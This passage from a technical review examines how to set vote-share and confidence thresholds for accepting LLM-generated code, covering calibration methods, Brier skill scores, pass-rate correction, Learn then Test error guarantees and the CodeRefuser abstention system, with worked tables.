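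If 6.5% of the 78 programs counted as correct at LiveCodeBench's 2% threshold were wrong, there would be five more errors in addition to the four already counted, and accepted error would be 11% instead of 4.9%. The true effect could be larger, because a wrong program that passes the hidden tests may also match the correct programs on model-written inputs and so receive the same high vote share.

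Adding tests can introduce labeling errors as well as remove them. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that adding generated tests cut the average share of wrong programs that passed from 8.3% to 2.1%. But on 134 of 257 problems, the new tests also failed some programs that had counted as correct. In a few cases those programs were wrong, while in others the new tests were too strict. If the tests wrongly fail a correct program with a high vote share, whoever sets the threshold will raise it unnecessarily.

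Functional tests do not measure every kind of fault. Kadam (2026) reports in *Beyond Passing Tests* that leading coding agents wrote code that worked but was insecure on about four in ten tasks of SusVibes, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. Samples that share a security flaw would agree on all ordinary inputs.

### One threshold that fitted two datasets

There is some evidence that a single threshold can work across datasets, though for a different kind of score. Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, judge one program at a time with a method called TRAILS:

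1. A language model reads the task description and lists different kinds of input that the program should handle.
2. The model writes inputs of each kind. The system runs the program on them, tries to repair any input that crashes it, and discards those it can't repair.
3. For each remaining input, a model sees the description, the input and the program's output, but not the code, and judges whether the output is right.
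4. The score is the fraction of outputs judged right, and the system accepts the program if the score reaches the threshold.

They tested it on 119 LiveCodeBench tasks, with programs from a small Qwen model, and on 161 Codeforces tasks from the CoCoClaNeL dataset, with programs written by people. The table compares three thresholds on two measures. MCC is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. P4 also has a maximum of 1 and is low if the method does badly on either correct or wrong programs.

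| Dataset and judging model | MCC at 0.6 / 0.7 / 0.8 | P4 at 0.6 / 0.7 / 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder | 0.63 / 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.78 / 0.81 / 0.83 |
| LiveCodeBench, Devstral | 0.55 / 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.74 / 0.75 / 0.75 |
| LiveCodeBench, Olmo | 0.58 / 0.60 / 0.61 | 0.77 / 0.79 / 0.80 |
| CoCoClaNeL, Qwen3-Coder | 0.21 / 0.26 / 0.25 | 0.50 / 0.59 / 0.62 |
| CoCoClaNeL, Devstral | 0.21 / 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.52 / 0.60 / 0.63 |
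| CoCoClaNeL, Olmo | 0.32 / 0.41 / 0.43 | 0.60 / 0.68 / 0.71 |

Before rounding, 0.8 was the best threshold in all six rows by P4 and in four by MCC. The gain over 0.7 was often tiny.

The TRAILS score may transfer better between benchmarks than a vote share. A correct program should produce right outputs on every benchmark, so its score should be close to 1 apart from the judging model's mistakes. A correct program's vote share, by contrast, varies with how often the model writes a correct program. The TRAILS score also doesn't depend on how much the wrong programs disagree with one another, on the sampling temperature or on which models contributed to the pool. Tasks with several valid outputs are less of a problem too, since the judge can accept any of them.

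However, the experiment was an easy test of transfer. Tambon and Papadakis picked one correct and one wrong program per task where they could, so the pass rate was about half in both datasets. Both datasets also consist of contest problems. Each program had at most nine inputs. With nine, thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 require six, seven and eight right outputs, so each step requires only one more right output. They also chose 0.8 on the same data. They warn that it may not suit new domains or models, and suggest calibrating it on labelled tasks in those cases.

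The best threshold was 0.8 on both benchmarks, but it worked less well on CoCoClaNeL. Depending on the judging model, between a quarter and a third of the roughly 70 wrong programs from LiveCodeBench passed in at least one of three runs, compared with between half and three fifths of the roughly 150 from CoCoClaNeL. A user who chose 0.8 because it worked on LiveCodeBench would accept far more wrong programs on CoCoClaNeL, though no other threshold in the table did much better there.

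### Benchmarks that models have nearly solved

Current models produce little wrong code for a threshold to filter on the older benchmarks. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports that leading models score 95% or more on both HumanEval and MBPP. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) reports that the best single model scores 97.4% on the Python part of HumanEval-X but only 86.2% on MBPP. Reported scores on BigCodeBench are much lower, at about 60% in the first source and 35.8% in the second. These two figures may differ because the sources used different subsets of the benchmark.

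At a pass rate of 97.4%, returning every program gives an accepted error of 2.6%, so even a perfect threshold could remove only 2.6 points. A threshold's performance would also be hard to measure, because the model would produce only about four wrong programs on HumanEval. A threshold that rejected all four could still have an actual false acceptance rate of up to 53%, at 95% confidence. Choosing between 0.70 and 0.84 on such data would mean fitting the threshold to a handful of tasks.

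The nature of those few failures is also unclear. According to *Vibe Coding*, most of the remaining error comes from noise in the datasets, such as wrong labels, rather than from the models' limitations. If so, a threshold high enough to reject the programs labeled wrong would reject correct ones. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), by contrast, five recent models attempted 24 HumanEval tasks under the EvalPlus tests, and between 3% and 12% of first attempts had bugs. These were mostly ordinary mistakes, such as a loop that stopped one number too early. A vote could catch such mistakes if they didn't appear in every sample. With so few tasks, neither explanation is certain.

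Models may also have seen the answers in training. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* cites earlier findings that 8% to 18% of HumanEval overlaps directly with training data. A model that has memorized a solution will probably repeat it in most samples, which would raise the vote share on that task but not on new ones.

Kadam tested ten techniques for making generated code more readable, efficient or secure. On HumanEval+, almost all of them lowered the pass rates of the two strongest models. On contest problems published after the models' training data ended, no technique had a clear effect on correctness. Kadam attributes much of the loss to HumanEval+ itself, because scores on it are already near the maximum and its problems are probably in the training data. A vote threshold chosen on HumanEval+ could be just as specific to that benchmark, so it is better to measure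 one on recent tasks that the model still sometimes fails.

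## Setting the threshold from labelled tasks

Someone who has a few hundred suitable tasks with tests can run the vote on each of them, check every majority program and see where the threshold ought to lie. The most direct way is to try every possible threshold and keep the one with the highest accuracy, the fraction of decisions to accept or abstain that are right. With the pass rate p, true acceptance rate T and false acceptance rate F,

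accuracy = pT + (1 − p)(1 − F).

### The most accurate threshold

Sharma and David chose a threshold this way for GPT-3.5 on LiveCodeBench, which then had 831 problems. They drew five programs per problem, grouped them by symbolic execution and summed −log(share) over the groups to get a disagreement score. Semantic entropy also multiplies each term by the group's share. Without that factor, if every sample counts equally, a 4–1 split scores 1.83 and a 3–2 split only 1.43, so the larger majority gets the higher disagreement score. Five equally weighted samples can split in only seven ways, which leaves few distinct thresholds to choose from.

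Sharma and David counted the model's top-ranked program as correct if it passed more than 90% of the tests. Most programs fell short, and the average pass rate was 47% of the tests on easy problems, 25% on medium ones and 18% on hard ones. A rule that always abstained would have looked accurate on such data, so they randomly discarded wrong programs to balance the two classes. They then chose the threshold on one half of the remaining data, tested it on the other half, and swapped the halves.

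| Score | Accuracy | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, samples weighted by token probability | 81.2% | 0.01% | 17.5% |
| Disagreement, samples counted equally | 77.8% | 0.01% | 20.3% |
| Token probability alone | 36.5% | 26.8% | 37.3% |

The 0.01% can't be right as printed, and neither can the 0.02% in the paper's introduction. With at most 831 decisions, a single wrong acceptance would be at least 0.12%. The three columns should also add up to 100%, but the first row adds up to 98.7%. Both problems mostly disappear if the figures are fractions mislabelled as percentages, so that 0.01 means 1% and 0.02 means 2%.

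On that reading, and if the classes ended up equal, the first rule accepted 65% of correct programs and 2% to 4% of wrong ones, so 3% to 6% of the programs it accepted from the balanced data were wrong. Real use would include the wrong programs that were discarded to balance the data. If a quarter of the model's programs are correct, the same acceptance rates would make 8% to 16% of the accepted programs wrong. The rule would still be a good filter, but it would not reduce errors "to near zero", the phrase used in the paper's summary. The same group's follow-up, *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, required a correct program to pass every test, and there the rule accepted over 6% of wrong programs on held-out problems.

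Balancing the classes also affects which threshold is most accurate. The next table shows the most accurate rule at four pass rates, using the made-up acceptance rates from the earlier comparison of six thresholds. The candidate rules also include returning everything and returning nothing.

| Pass rate | Most accurate rule | Accuracy | Accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | return every program | 85% | 15% |
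| 50% | threshold 0.50 (tied with 0.40) | 78% | 21% |
| 35% | threshold 0.60 | 80% | 24% |
| 6.5% | threshold 0.90 | 94% | 26% |

Balancing the classes before choosing a threshold gives one that suits a pass rate of 50%, rather than the actual pass rate of the model in use. With a threshold of 0.50 chosen this way, 33% of accepted programs would be wrong at a pass rate of 35%, and 79% would be wrong at a pass rate of 6.5%.

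Even with the right pass rate, the most accurate rule accepts many wrong programs. Returning a wrong program and withholding a correct one reduce accuracy equally, so maximising accuracy means accepting any program that is more likely right than wrong, which few users would want.

### Costs and benefits

A better rule starts from what the two outcomes are worth. Let b be the benefit of returning a correct program and c the cost of returning a wrong one, both compared with abstaining. If a program has probability q of being correct, returning it is worth qb − (1 − q)c on average. This is positive when

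q > c / (c + b).

Suppose accepting a correct program saves a developer 20 minutes, and accepting a wrong one adds three hours of debugging. The cut-off is then 180/200, or 0.90. If the time saved and the time lost are equal, the cut-off is 0.50, which maximises accuracy.

The cut-off applies to each program separately. A program with exactly a 0.90 probability of being correct is barely worth returning. Most accepted programs will be above that, so the error rate among accepted programs should be below 10%. A user who instead wants that rate to average 10% could accept some programs below 0.90, but would expect to lose by returning each of them.

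A third option may be to review code before using it. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, suggest using high-confidence code after a light review, reviewing medium-confidence code carefully and rejecting the rest. The same arithmetic gives the boundaries. Suppose a careful review takes nine minutes and finds every error, and the light review takes no time. Careful review is then better than discarding when 20q > 9, which means q > 0.45. Skipping it is better when 180(1 − q) < 9, which means q > 0.95. Having a reviewer available raises the threshold for using code without careful review from 0.90 to 0.95, but it also allows many programs to be used that the simpler rule would have withheld.

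### From a vote share to a probability

All of this requires the probability that the majority program is correct. A vote share of 0.90 only means that 90% of the samples behave alike, and the program's chance of being correct may be higher or lower. A score is calibrated if it matches that chance, so that, for example, 90% of the programs that score 0.90 are correct. Two common methods use labelled tasks to turn a raw score into a calibrated one.

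Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve,

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αs + β))),

where s is the score. The fit chooses α and β to make the observed passes and failures as probable as possible. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the tasks by score, and wherever a higher score has a lower pass rate than the one below it, it merges the two and gives both their average.

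The table applies both methods to the ten tasks from the first section.

| Vote share | Majority program | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | passes | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | passes | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.85 | fails | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | passes | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | passes | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.55 | passes | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.45 | fails | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | passes | 0.38 | 0.50 |
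| 0.30 | fails | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| 0.20 | fails | 0.19 | 0.00 |

If returning a wrong program does four times as much harm as returning a correct one does good, the cut-off is a 0.80 probability of being correct. The Platt curve reaches 0.80 at a vote share of 0.78, so the rule would return the top four programs, one of which is wrong. Isotonic regression would return only the top two, and it gives them a probability of 1 based on just two programs.

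Both methods preserve the order of the scores, apart from ties, so a cut-off on the probability is still a threshold on the vote share. Calibration helps place the threshold, but it can't make the vote better at separating correct programs from wrong ones. *When to Answer and When to Defer* also reports that calibration often corrects the probabilities without improving the ranking that a filter needs.

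### Brier score and skill

The Brier score measures how far the predicted probabilities q are from the outcomes. It is the average of (q − y)², where y is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Always predicting the pass rate p gives a score of p(1 − p), which can be very low. At a pass rate of 6.5%, it is 0.061.

The Brier skill score therefore compares the two:

skill = 1 − (Brier score) / (p(1 − p)).

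The skill score is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the pass rate, and negative for worse ones. Spiess and colleagues mention that the German weather service regards 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and that FiveThirtyEight reported about 0.13 for its predictions of World Cup matches.

In the ten-task example, always predicting 60% gives a Brier score of 0.24. Platt scaling gives 0.17, a skill of 0.28, and isotonic regression gives 0.125, a skill of 0.48. But these scores come from the same ten tasks the methods were fitted to. Isotonic regression fits them more closely because it is more flexible, and it could easily do worse on new tasks.

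Another common measure, expected calibration error, sorts programs into bins by predicted probability and averages the gap between prediction and pass rate in each bin. It can be close to zero even when the predictions are useless. If a score contains no information about correctness, Platt scaling gives every program a predicted probability close to the overall pass rate. All the programs then fall into one bin, where the prediction is right on average. Spiess and colleagues call this "bucket collapse".

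### Calibrating token probabilities

In the earlier of two studies of calibration for generated code, Spiess and colleagues used one program per task from GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to their own code with the test results. The raw probabilities were poorly calibrated. Among single-line completions with an average token probability above 90%, only 52% passed the tests.

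Platt scaling raised the skill of GPT-3.5's whole-program probability (the product of its token probabilities) from −1.70 to 0.15 on HumanEval and from −2.50 to 0.07 on MBPP. Scaling could need more than 64 labelled examples to give a positive skill, and results kept improving into the hundreds. Since a vote gives only one labelled majority program per task, a curve for vote shares would presumably need at least that many tasks.

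Rathnasuriya and Yang were less successful with four newer open models. They first tested how well different scores rank programs, using 17 scores computed from the generated programs and six computed before the model had written any code. For each combination of model and benchmark (HumanEval+ or MBPP+), the best of the 17 had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70, and the best score varied between these combinations. The six early scores did no better, with a highest AUROC of 0.70 and most between 0.52 and 0.62. Some of the 17 compared the text of up to ten samples, but none was a vote share.

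They then accepted only the programs in which the model was most confident, measured by average token probability. Qwen2.5-Coder's pass rate on MBPP+ rose from 65.9% for all programs to 80.0% for the most confident quarter. CodeLlama's also rose, DeepSeek-Coder's hardly changed, and OpenCoder's fell from 71.2% to 67.4%. The quarter contains only about 95 programs, so OpenCoder's drop could be chance, but there was no large gain.

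On BigCodeBench, the filter helped two models slightly and failed for the other two, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama. No program in either model's most confident tenth passed. CodeLlama's most confident quarter, 285 programs, also contained none that passed, whereas a random selection of that size would have contained about 19. Filtering by entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, also left no passing program in the top tenth for either model.

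The Qwen2.5-Coder result calls for some caution. The model does about as well as DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, but passes only 8.2% of BigCodeBench, compared with DeepSeek-Coder's 20.6%. Many of its programs may have failed for a reason such as formatting, which token probabilities would not reflect.

Finally, Rathnasuriya and Yang calibrated the scores, fitting each curve on four fifths of the programs and testing it on the rest. These are the Brier scores for average token probability with Platt scaling:

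| Model and benchmark | Before | After | Always predicting the pass rate | Skill after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, MBPP+ | 0.459 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, MBPP+ | 0.300 | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.001 |
| OpenCoder, MBPP+ | 0.250 | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP+ | 0.273 | 0.223 | 0.225 | 0.010 |
| CodeLlama, BigCodeBench | 0.856 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, BigCodeBench | 0.659 | 0.164 | 0.164 | 0.000 |
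| OpenCoder, BigCodeBench | 0.666 | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, BigCodeBench | 0.781 | 0.075 | 0.076 | 0.003 |

Calibration corrected the probabilities but left them almost useless for deciding which programs to accept. CodeLlama's calibrated probabilities on MBPP+ must nearly all be close to 46%, so a cut-off of 0.90 would reject every program and a cut-off of 0.30 would accept every one. The highest skill for any combination of score, model and benchmark was 0.041. Isotonic regression usually did slightly worse than Platt scaling.

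Asking the models to abstain did not work either. Rathnasuriya and Yang told them to answer only if they were more than 95% sure and otherwise to write "I don't know". One MBPP task asks whether a number is the difference of two squares. OpenCoder wrote a program that checks for a sum of two squares, and the other models also tended to write code instead of abstaining.

A model update can also make a cut-off unsuitable. Rathnasuriya and Yang found that the average confidence of OpenCoder's failing MBPP+ programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92 after instruction tuning, while the AUROC of that confidence stayed close to 0.5. A cut-off of 0.90 would have been above the average for failing programs before the tuning but below it afterwards.

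### Whether vote shares calibrate better

Rathnasuriya and Yang tested filtering and calibration using token confidence and entropy, not vote share. Their results show that calibration can't fix a weak score, but they don't show that vote share is weak.

Votes will probably do better, because calibration can reach a higher skill when the score ranks programs better. If the scores of correct and wrong programs follow bell curves of equal width and half of the programs are correct, an AUROC of 0.57 allows a skill of only about 0.015. An AUROC of 0.84, which the best behaviour-based scores reached on LiveCodeBench, allows about 0.36. More directly, Bouchard and colleagues found that their scores based on whether samples behave alike had the highest AUROC in 11 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and were the best calibrated in most settings.

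Rathnasuriya and Yang's sampling experiment also suggests this. They drew 50 programs per task on MBPP+, and most tasks were either solved reliably or never solved. CodeLlama left about 90 of the 378 tasks unsolved, and the two best models each left 45 to 50. Vote shares would separate these two kinds of task well only if the failing programs behaved differently from one another. The experiment didn't group the programs by behaviour, so it doesn't show whether they did.

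### Calibrating groups of tasks

A score can be calibrated on average and still be wrong for every kind of task. Suppose a model's programs pass 85% of the time in Python and 55% of the time in Rust, with equally many tasks in each language. If the score gives every program a 70% probability of passing, it is perfectly calibrated overall but 15 points too low for Python and 15 points too high for Rust. A user with a cut-off of 80% would reject all the Python programs, even though their pass rate is above the cut-off.

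Multicalibration requires the probabilities to be right within each of several groups, which may overlap. Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025), in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, grouped programs by language, length and complexity. Their most elaborate method works as follows:

1. Start with the model's average token probability for its whole output, including its reasoning.
2. Look through every group, and every range of probabilities above or below some value, for the largest gap between predicted and actual pass rates. Gaps that affect more programs count for more.
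3. Fit a curve like Platt's to the programs in that group and range, and correct their probabilities.
4. Repeat until the Brier score on a separate set of tasks stops improving.

They drew ten programs per task from each of three open models. Besides LiveCodeBench, they used MultiPL-E, which contains HumanEval tasks in 18 languages, and McEval, which covers 40 languages. The table gives the skill scores for two of the models.

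| Model and benchmark | Uncalibrated | Platt scaling | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, LiveCodeBench | −0.54 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, MultiPL-E | −0.35 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, McEval | −0.24 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| gpt-oss-20B, LiveCodeBench | −0.08 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-20B, MultiPL-E | −2.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| gpt-oss-20B, McEval | −0.23 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

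Multicalibration beat Platt scaling in all eight combinations that Campos and colleagues report, by 0.20 on average. The 0.37 gain in the paper's summary matches the improvement for one model on McEval but is well above this average.

The largest gain, for gpt-oss-20B on LiveCodeBench, may have come from grouping by length singling out empty answers, which any working system would reject anyway. Most of that model's failures were empty answers, and 91% of the programs it did produce were correct. For Qwen3-Coder, Campos and colleagues repeated the test without the empty answers, and grouping still gave a skill of 0.42, compared with 0.28 for a simple ungrouped method.

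For Qwen3-Coder on McEval, the average squared gap between predicted and actual pass rates for Rust was 0.56 before calibration, 0.25 after Platt scaling and 0.04 after multicalibration. Platt scaling made the probabilities about right overall, but those for Rust were still typically off by about 50 percentage points. Language was the most useful single grouping, and complexity the least.

Finer groups need more labelled tasks. Campos and colleagues also tried correcting each group within narrow bands of probability. This did worse than Platt scaling in seven of the eight combinations, and they note that it is prone to overfitting because some bands contain very few programs.

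They calibrated token probabilities, but the same procedure would work for vote shares. A single cut-off of 0.90 on the corrected probability would then mean a different vote threshold for each group, perhaps 0.60 for short Python functions and 0.85 for long Rust ones. Groups could also be based on the causes of wrong majorities described earlier, with one group for tasks that only return "YES" or "NO", for example.

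The groups may need to be as small as one user. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* examined over 24 million interactions with code suggestions in programmers' editors. A single Platt curve for all users did not consistently make the confidence scores more useful, but curves for individual users could help if there was enough data. These results concern whether developers accepted a suggestion, not whether it was correct.

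### Correcting for a new pass rate

Calibrated probabilities contain the pass rate of the labelled tasks, so they are wrong for a set of tasks with a different one. If only the mix of correct and wrong majority programs has changed, there is an exact correction. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a program is correct are the odds for the whole set of tasks, p/(1 − p), times a factor that depends only on the program's score. Changing the pass rate from p to p′ therefore gives

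new odds = old odds × [p′/(1 − p′)] / [p/(1 − p)].

If a program has a calibrated probability of 90% on tasks with a pass rate of 85%, its odds of being correct are 0.90/0.10 = 9, and the odds for the whole set are 0.85/0.15 = 5.67. At a pass rate of 35%, the odds for the whole set are 0.35/0.65 = 0.54, so the same score gives the program odds of 9 × 0.54/5.67 = 0.86, or a probability of about 46%. The 90% was mostly due to the easy tasks, because the program's score was only 9/5.67, or 1.6, times as likely for a correct program as for a wrong one.

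| Calibrated at a pass rate of 85% | At 95% | At 35% | At 6.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 97% | 46% | 10% |
| 95% | 98% | 64% | 19% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 90% | 55% |

To keep a cut-off of 0.90 at a pass rate of 35%, the user would have to accept only programs with a probability of about 99% or higher on the old curve. With Platt scaling, the correction lowers β by 2.35 and leaves α unchanged. The same formula undoes the effect of balancing the classes. For example, a program with a 50% chance of being correct in a balanced set has a 25% chance where a quarter of all programs are correct.

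A small sample of labelled tasks gives only a rough estimate of the new pass rate. If someone checks 50 majority programs and about 35% are correct, the true pass rate could plausibly be from 22% to 48%. The corrected probability in the example would then lie between 31% and 59%. That is enough to rule out a cut-off of 0.90, but not to decide about one of 0.50.

The correction also fails if the scores behave differently on the new tasks, which is the vote shift described earlier. Spiess and colleagues tested reusing a Platt curve on a different benchmark without any correction. Their score was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its own code was correct. Between HumanEval and MBPP, where GPT-3.5's pass rates were 65% and 72%, the average skill fell only from 0.14 to 0.12.

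A curve for a different score, the probability of the whole output, had an average skill of 0.12 on single-line completions, but this fell to −1.28 when the curve fitted to those completions was applied to whole functions. GPT-3.5 passed 33% of the line completions and roughly twice that share of the functions, but the change in pass rate is probably not the only cause. A whole function has many more tokens than a line, so multiplying their probabilities gives a far smaller number, whether or not the function is correct. Correcting for the pass rate would not remove that part of the error.

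*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* reports a similar failure with thresholds on token entropy, which were used to decide when a model should choose its next token more carefully. The method lowered the pass rate on HumanEval in five of six set-ups when its thresholds were fitted to another code dataset. The paper attributes this to differences between the datasets, but doesn't show that thresholds fitted to HumanEval would have worked.

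For vote shares, a user can check for such a shift by labelling some of the new tasks and comparing the corrected probabilities with how often the programs pass. If programs that should be correct 90% of the time pass only 70% of the time, the user has to fit a new curve. Even a curve that matches the new tasks is an estimate, so a user who needs a firm limit on the error has to choose the threshold in a different way.

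## Thresholds with an error guarantee

A threshold that kept accepted error below 5% on a few hundred labelled tasks may have done so partly by luck. Trying more thresholds makes it more likely that one looks good by chance. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) address both problems in *Learn then Test*, a general method for adjusting a machine learning system so that its error stays below a stated limit. The user chooses the limit, such as 5%, and a confidence level, such as 90%. The method returns the settings that meet the limit with that confidence, or none if the data don't support any.

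### Testing each threshold

For a vote threshold, the method works as follows:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the labelled tasks, known as calibration tasks.
2. For each candidate, start from the hypothesis that its true accepted error is above the limit.
3. Count the programs that the rule returns on the calibration tasks, and how many of them are wrong. Then calculate the chance of seeing so few wrong programs if the true accepted error were exactly at the limit. This chance is the p-value.
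4. Keep the candidate if its p-value is small enough, after correcting for the number of tests.
5. Use any of the thresholds kept. The lowest usually makes sense, because it returns the most programs.

If the rule returns n programs, k of them are wrong and the limit is α, the p-value is a binomial tail:

p = the sum, for i from 0 to k, of (n choose i) · α^i · (1 − α)^(n − i).

The simplest correction for multiple tests is Bonferroni's, which divides the allowed error probability equally among the tests. At 90% confidence that probability is 10%, so each of five candidates needs a p-value of 2% or less.

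Fixed-sequence testing is often better. The user tests the candidates in an order chosen in advance, normally from the strictest to the most lenient, and stops at the first failure. Each test can then use the whole 10%. Suppose 0.60 is the first threshold in the sequence whose true accepted error is above the limit. The procedure can wrongly certify a threshold only if 0.60 passes its test, which happens at most 10% of the time.

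Here is an invented example with a limit of 5%:

| Threshold | Programs returned | Wrong | Observed error | p-value | Fixed-sequence result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 60 | 0 | 0% | 0.046 | keep |
| 0.80 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.037 | keep |
| 0.70 | 140 | 3 | 2.1% | 0.077 | keep |
| 0.60 | 180 | 6 | 3.3% | 0.200 | stop |
| 0.50 | 220 | 12 | 5.5% | not tested | – |

The user would choose 0.70. Someone who took the lowest threshold with an observed error under 5% would choose 0.60, but a threshold with a true error of 5% would show an observed error that low or lower one time in five. With Bonferroni's correction, none of the five thresholds would pass.

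Accepted error doesn't always fall as the threshold rises. In the ten-task example from the first section, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 increases accepted error from 20% to 33%, because the rule drops two correct programs and keeps the wrong one. Learn then Test suits this problem because, unlike several earlier methods, it doesn't need the error to move in only one direction as the threshold changes.

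The 90% refers to the calibration. If many people each drew their own calibration tasks and followed the procedure, at most 10% of them would get a threshold whose true error rate among accepted programs was above 5%. The others would still accept some wrong programs, but no more than 5% on average.

### How many labelled tasks it takes

If none of the n returned programs is wrong, the p-value is (1 − α)^n. For a limit of α = 5%, this first drops below 10% at n = 45, since 0.95^45 is 0.099. For a limit of 2%, it does so at n = 114. The next table gives the number of returned programs needed for 90% confidence when some of them are wrong.

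| Limit on accepted error | None wrong | One wrong | Two wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 38 | 52 |
| 5% | 45 | 77 | 105 |
| 2% | 114 | 194 | 265 |

The 45 programs have to be returned by the rule, so a rule with 40% coverage needs about 113 labelled tasks. The 33 error-free programs from Ravuri and Amarasinghe's strictest LiveCodeBench threshold would be too few.

HumanEval is very small for this purpose. Using 60% of its tasks for calibration and the rest for testing leaves 98 for calibration. That is too few to certify any threshold at a 2% error limit, even if the model solves every task. A 5% limit requires no errors among at least 45 returned programs, or one error among at least 77.

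These counts are also minimums, because they allow no errors. A threshold with a true accepted error of 1%, well within a 5% limit, would still return at least one wrong program among 45 about 36% of the time and so fail the test. With ten candidate thresholds, Bonferroni's correction raises the requirement for a 5% limit from 45 returned programs without an error to 90.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids that problem but can fail if the first threshold is too strict. If that threshold returns only 20 programs, its p-value can't be lower than 0.36, and the procedure stops before certifying anything. In a test on image classification with a 15% limit, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out every threshold that accepted fewer than 25 of the 5,000 calibration images. For a 5% limit, a sensible first threshold would be one likely to return well over 45 programs.

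### CodeRefuser

Zhou and colleagues applied Learn then Test to generated code in a system called CodeRefuser, which decides whether a model should attempt a task at all. They measure difficulty by H@k, the chance that k randomly chosen samples are all wrong, which is one minus pass@k. They set k to 3 and say that the model should abstain if H@3 is above 0.2. If three of ten samples are correct, H@3 is 35/120, or 0.29, so the model should abstain. If four are correct, H@3 is 20/120, or 0.17, so the model should answer.

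During calibration, the system draws samples for each labelled task, uses the benchmark's tests to compute H@3, and looks for settings that keep the risk below 0.2 with 90% confidence. It has no such tests for a new task, so it groups 64 programs by their outputs on model-written test cases and applies one of two rules. The cluster-ratio rule abstains if no group's share of the samples reaches the threshold, which makes it the same as the vote-share rule. The other rule abstains if the groups' entropy is too high, although its printed formula, like Sharma and David's score, doesn't weight the groups by size.

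The experiments used four open models of 7 to 33 billion parameters, a temperature of 0.8, and a random 60% of each benchmark for calibration. Zhou and colleagues compared CodeRefuser with five other methods:

- **Execution** estimates H@3 from model-written tests, trusting their expected outputs, and abstains if the estimate is above 0.2.
- **CodeHalu**, a detector of faulty programs, also treats model-written tests as correct.
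- **Perplexity** uses the model's token probabilities as the score within Learn then Test.
- **NLI** uses the model's own judgement of whether its answers are consistent.
- **CLM**, a method for ordinary text, abstains if no response qualifies for a calibrated set of acceptable ones.

The table gives precision and F1 on HumanEval, in that order. Precision is the percentage of abstentions that were right, and F1 combines it with recall.

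| Method | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder | CodeLlama | WizardCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 39.3 / 55.3 | 24.3 / 38.2 | 72.2 / 83.8 | 35.5 / 51.6 |
| CodeHalu | 38.6 / 55.7 | 22.8 / 36.8 | 73.1 / 82.9 | 33.1 / 49.0 |
| Perplexity | 36.4 / 53.4 | 22.2 / 21.4 | 72.3 / 81.7 | 40.9 / 37.1 |
| NLI | 49.3 / 52.4 | 17.7 / 30.1 | 77.9 / 62.8 | 31.7 / 48.2 |
| CLM | 36.4 / 53.4 | 22.2 / 21.4 | 71.3 / 64.4 | 37.7 / 51.5 |
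| CodeRefuser, entropy | 63.6 / 66.7 | 47.4 / 50.9 | 91.7 / 89.2 | 62.7 / 66.7 |
| CodeRefuser, cluster ratio | 72.0 / 69.9 | 73.3 / 53.9 | 91.7 / 91.7 | 61.4 / 66.1 |

CodeRefuser's reported precision was on average 26.5 points higher than the best competitor's, a figure that matches the cluster-ratio rule's results on HumanEval. The same comparison on MBPP gives about 18 points. Giving perplexity and CLM 256 samples instead of 64 did not close the gap, and the results changed little when k was 5.

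Some of the competitors are easy to beat, though. For each model, at least one competitor's precision and F1 imply a recall of 100%. These competitors probably abstained on every task, in which case their precision is just the share of tasks on which abstaining was correct: about 36% for DeepSeek-Coder, 18% for Qwen2.5-Coder, 72% for CodeLlama and 32% for WizardCoder.

Precision and F1 also describe the abstentions, but a user mostly cares about the tasks the model attempts. Combining those shares with the cluster-ratio results gives a rough description of the attempted tasks on HumanEval.

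| Model | Coverage | Tasks deserving abstention, before the rule | Among attempted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 66% | 36% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 90% | 18% | 11% |
| CodeLlama | 28% | 72% | 21% |
| WizardCoder | 63% | 32% | 14% |

The rule helped CodeLlama most, but with it the model attempted only slightly more than a quarter of the tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder's precision was high, at 73%, but its recall was low, as noted earlier.

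### What the guarantee covers

CodeRefuser's guarantee is weaker than these results, because of how Zhou and colleagues define the risk. A task's risk is its H@3 if the model attempts it and zero if the model abstains. Learn then Test then limits the average over all tasks, including the zeros:

coverage × (average H@3 among attempted tasks) ≤ 0.2.

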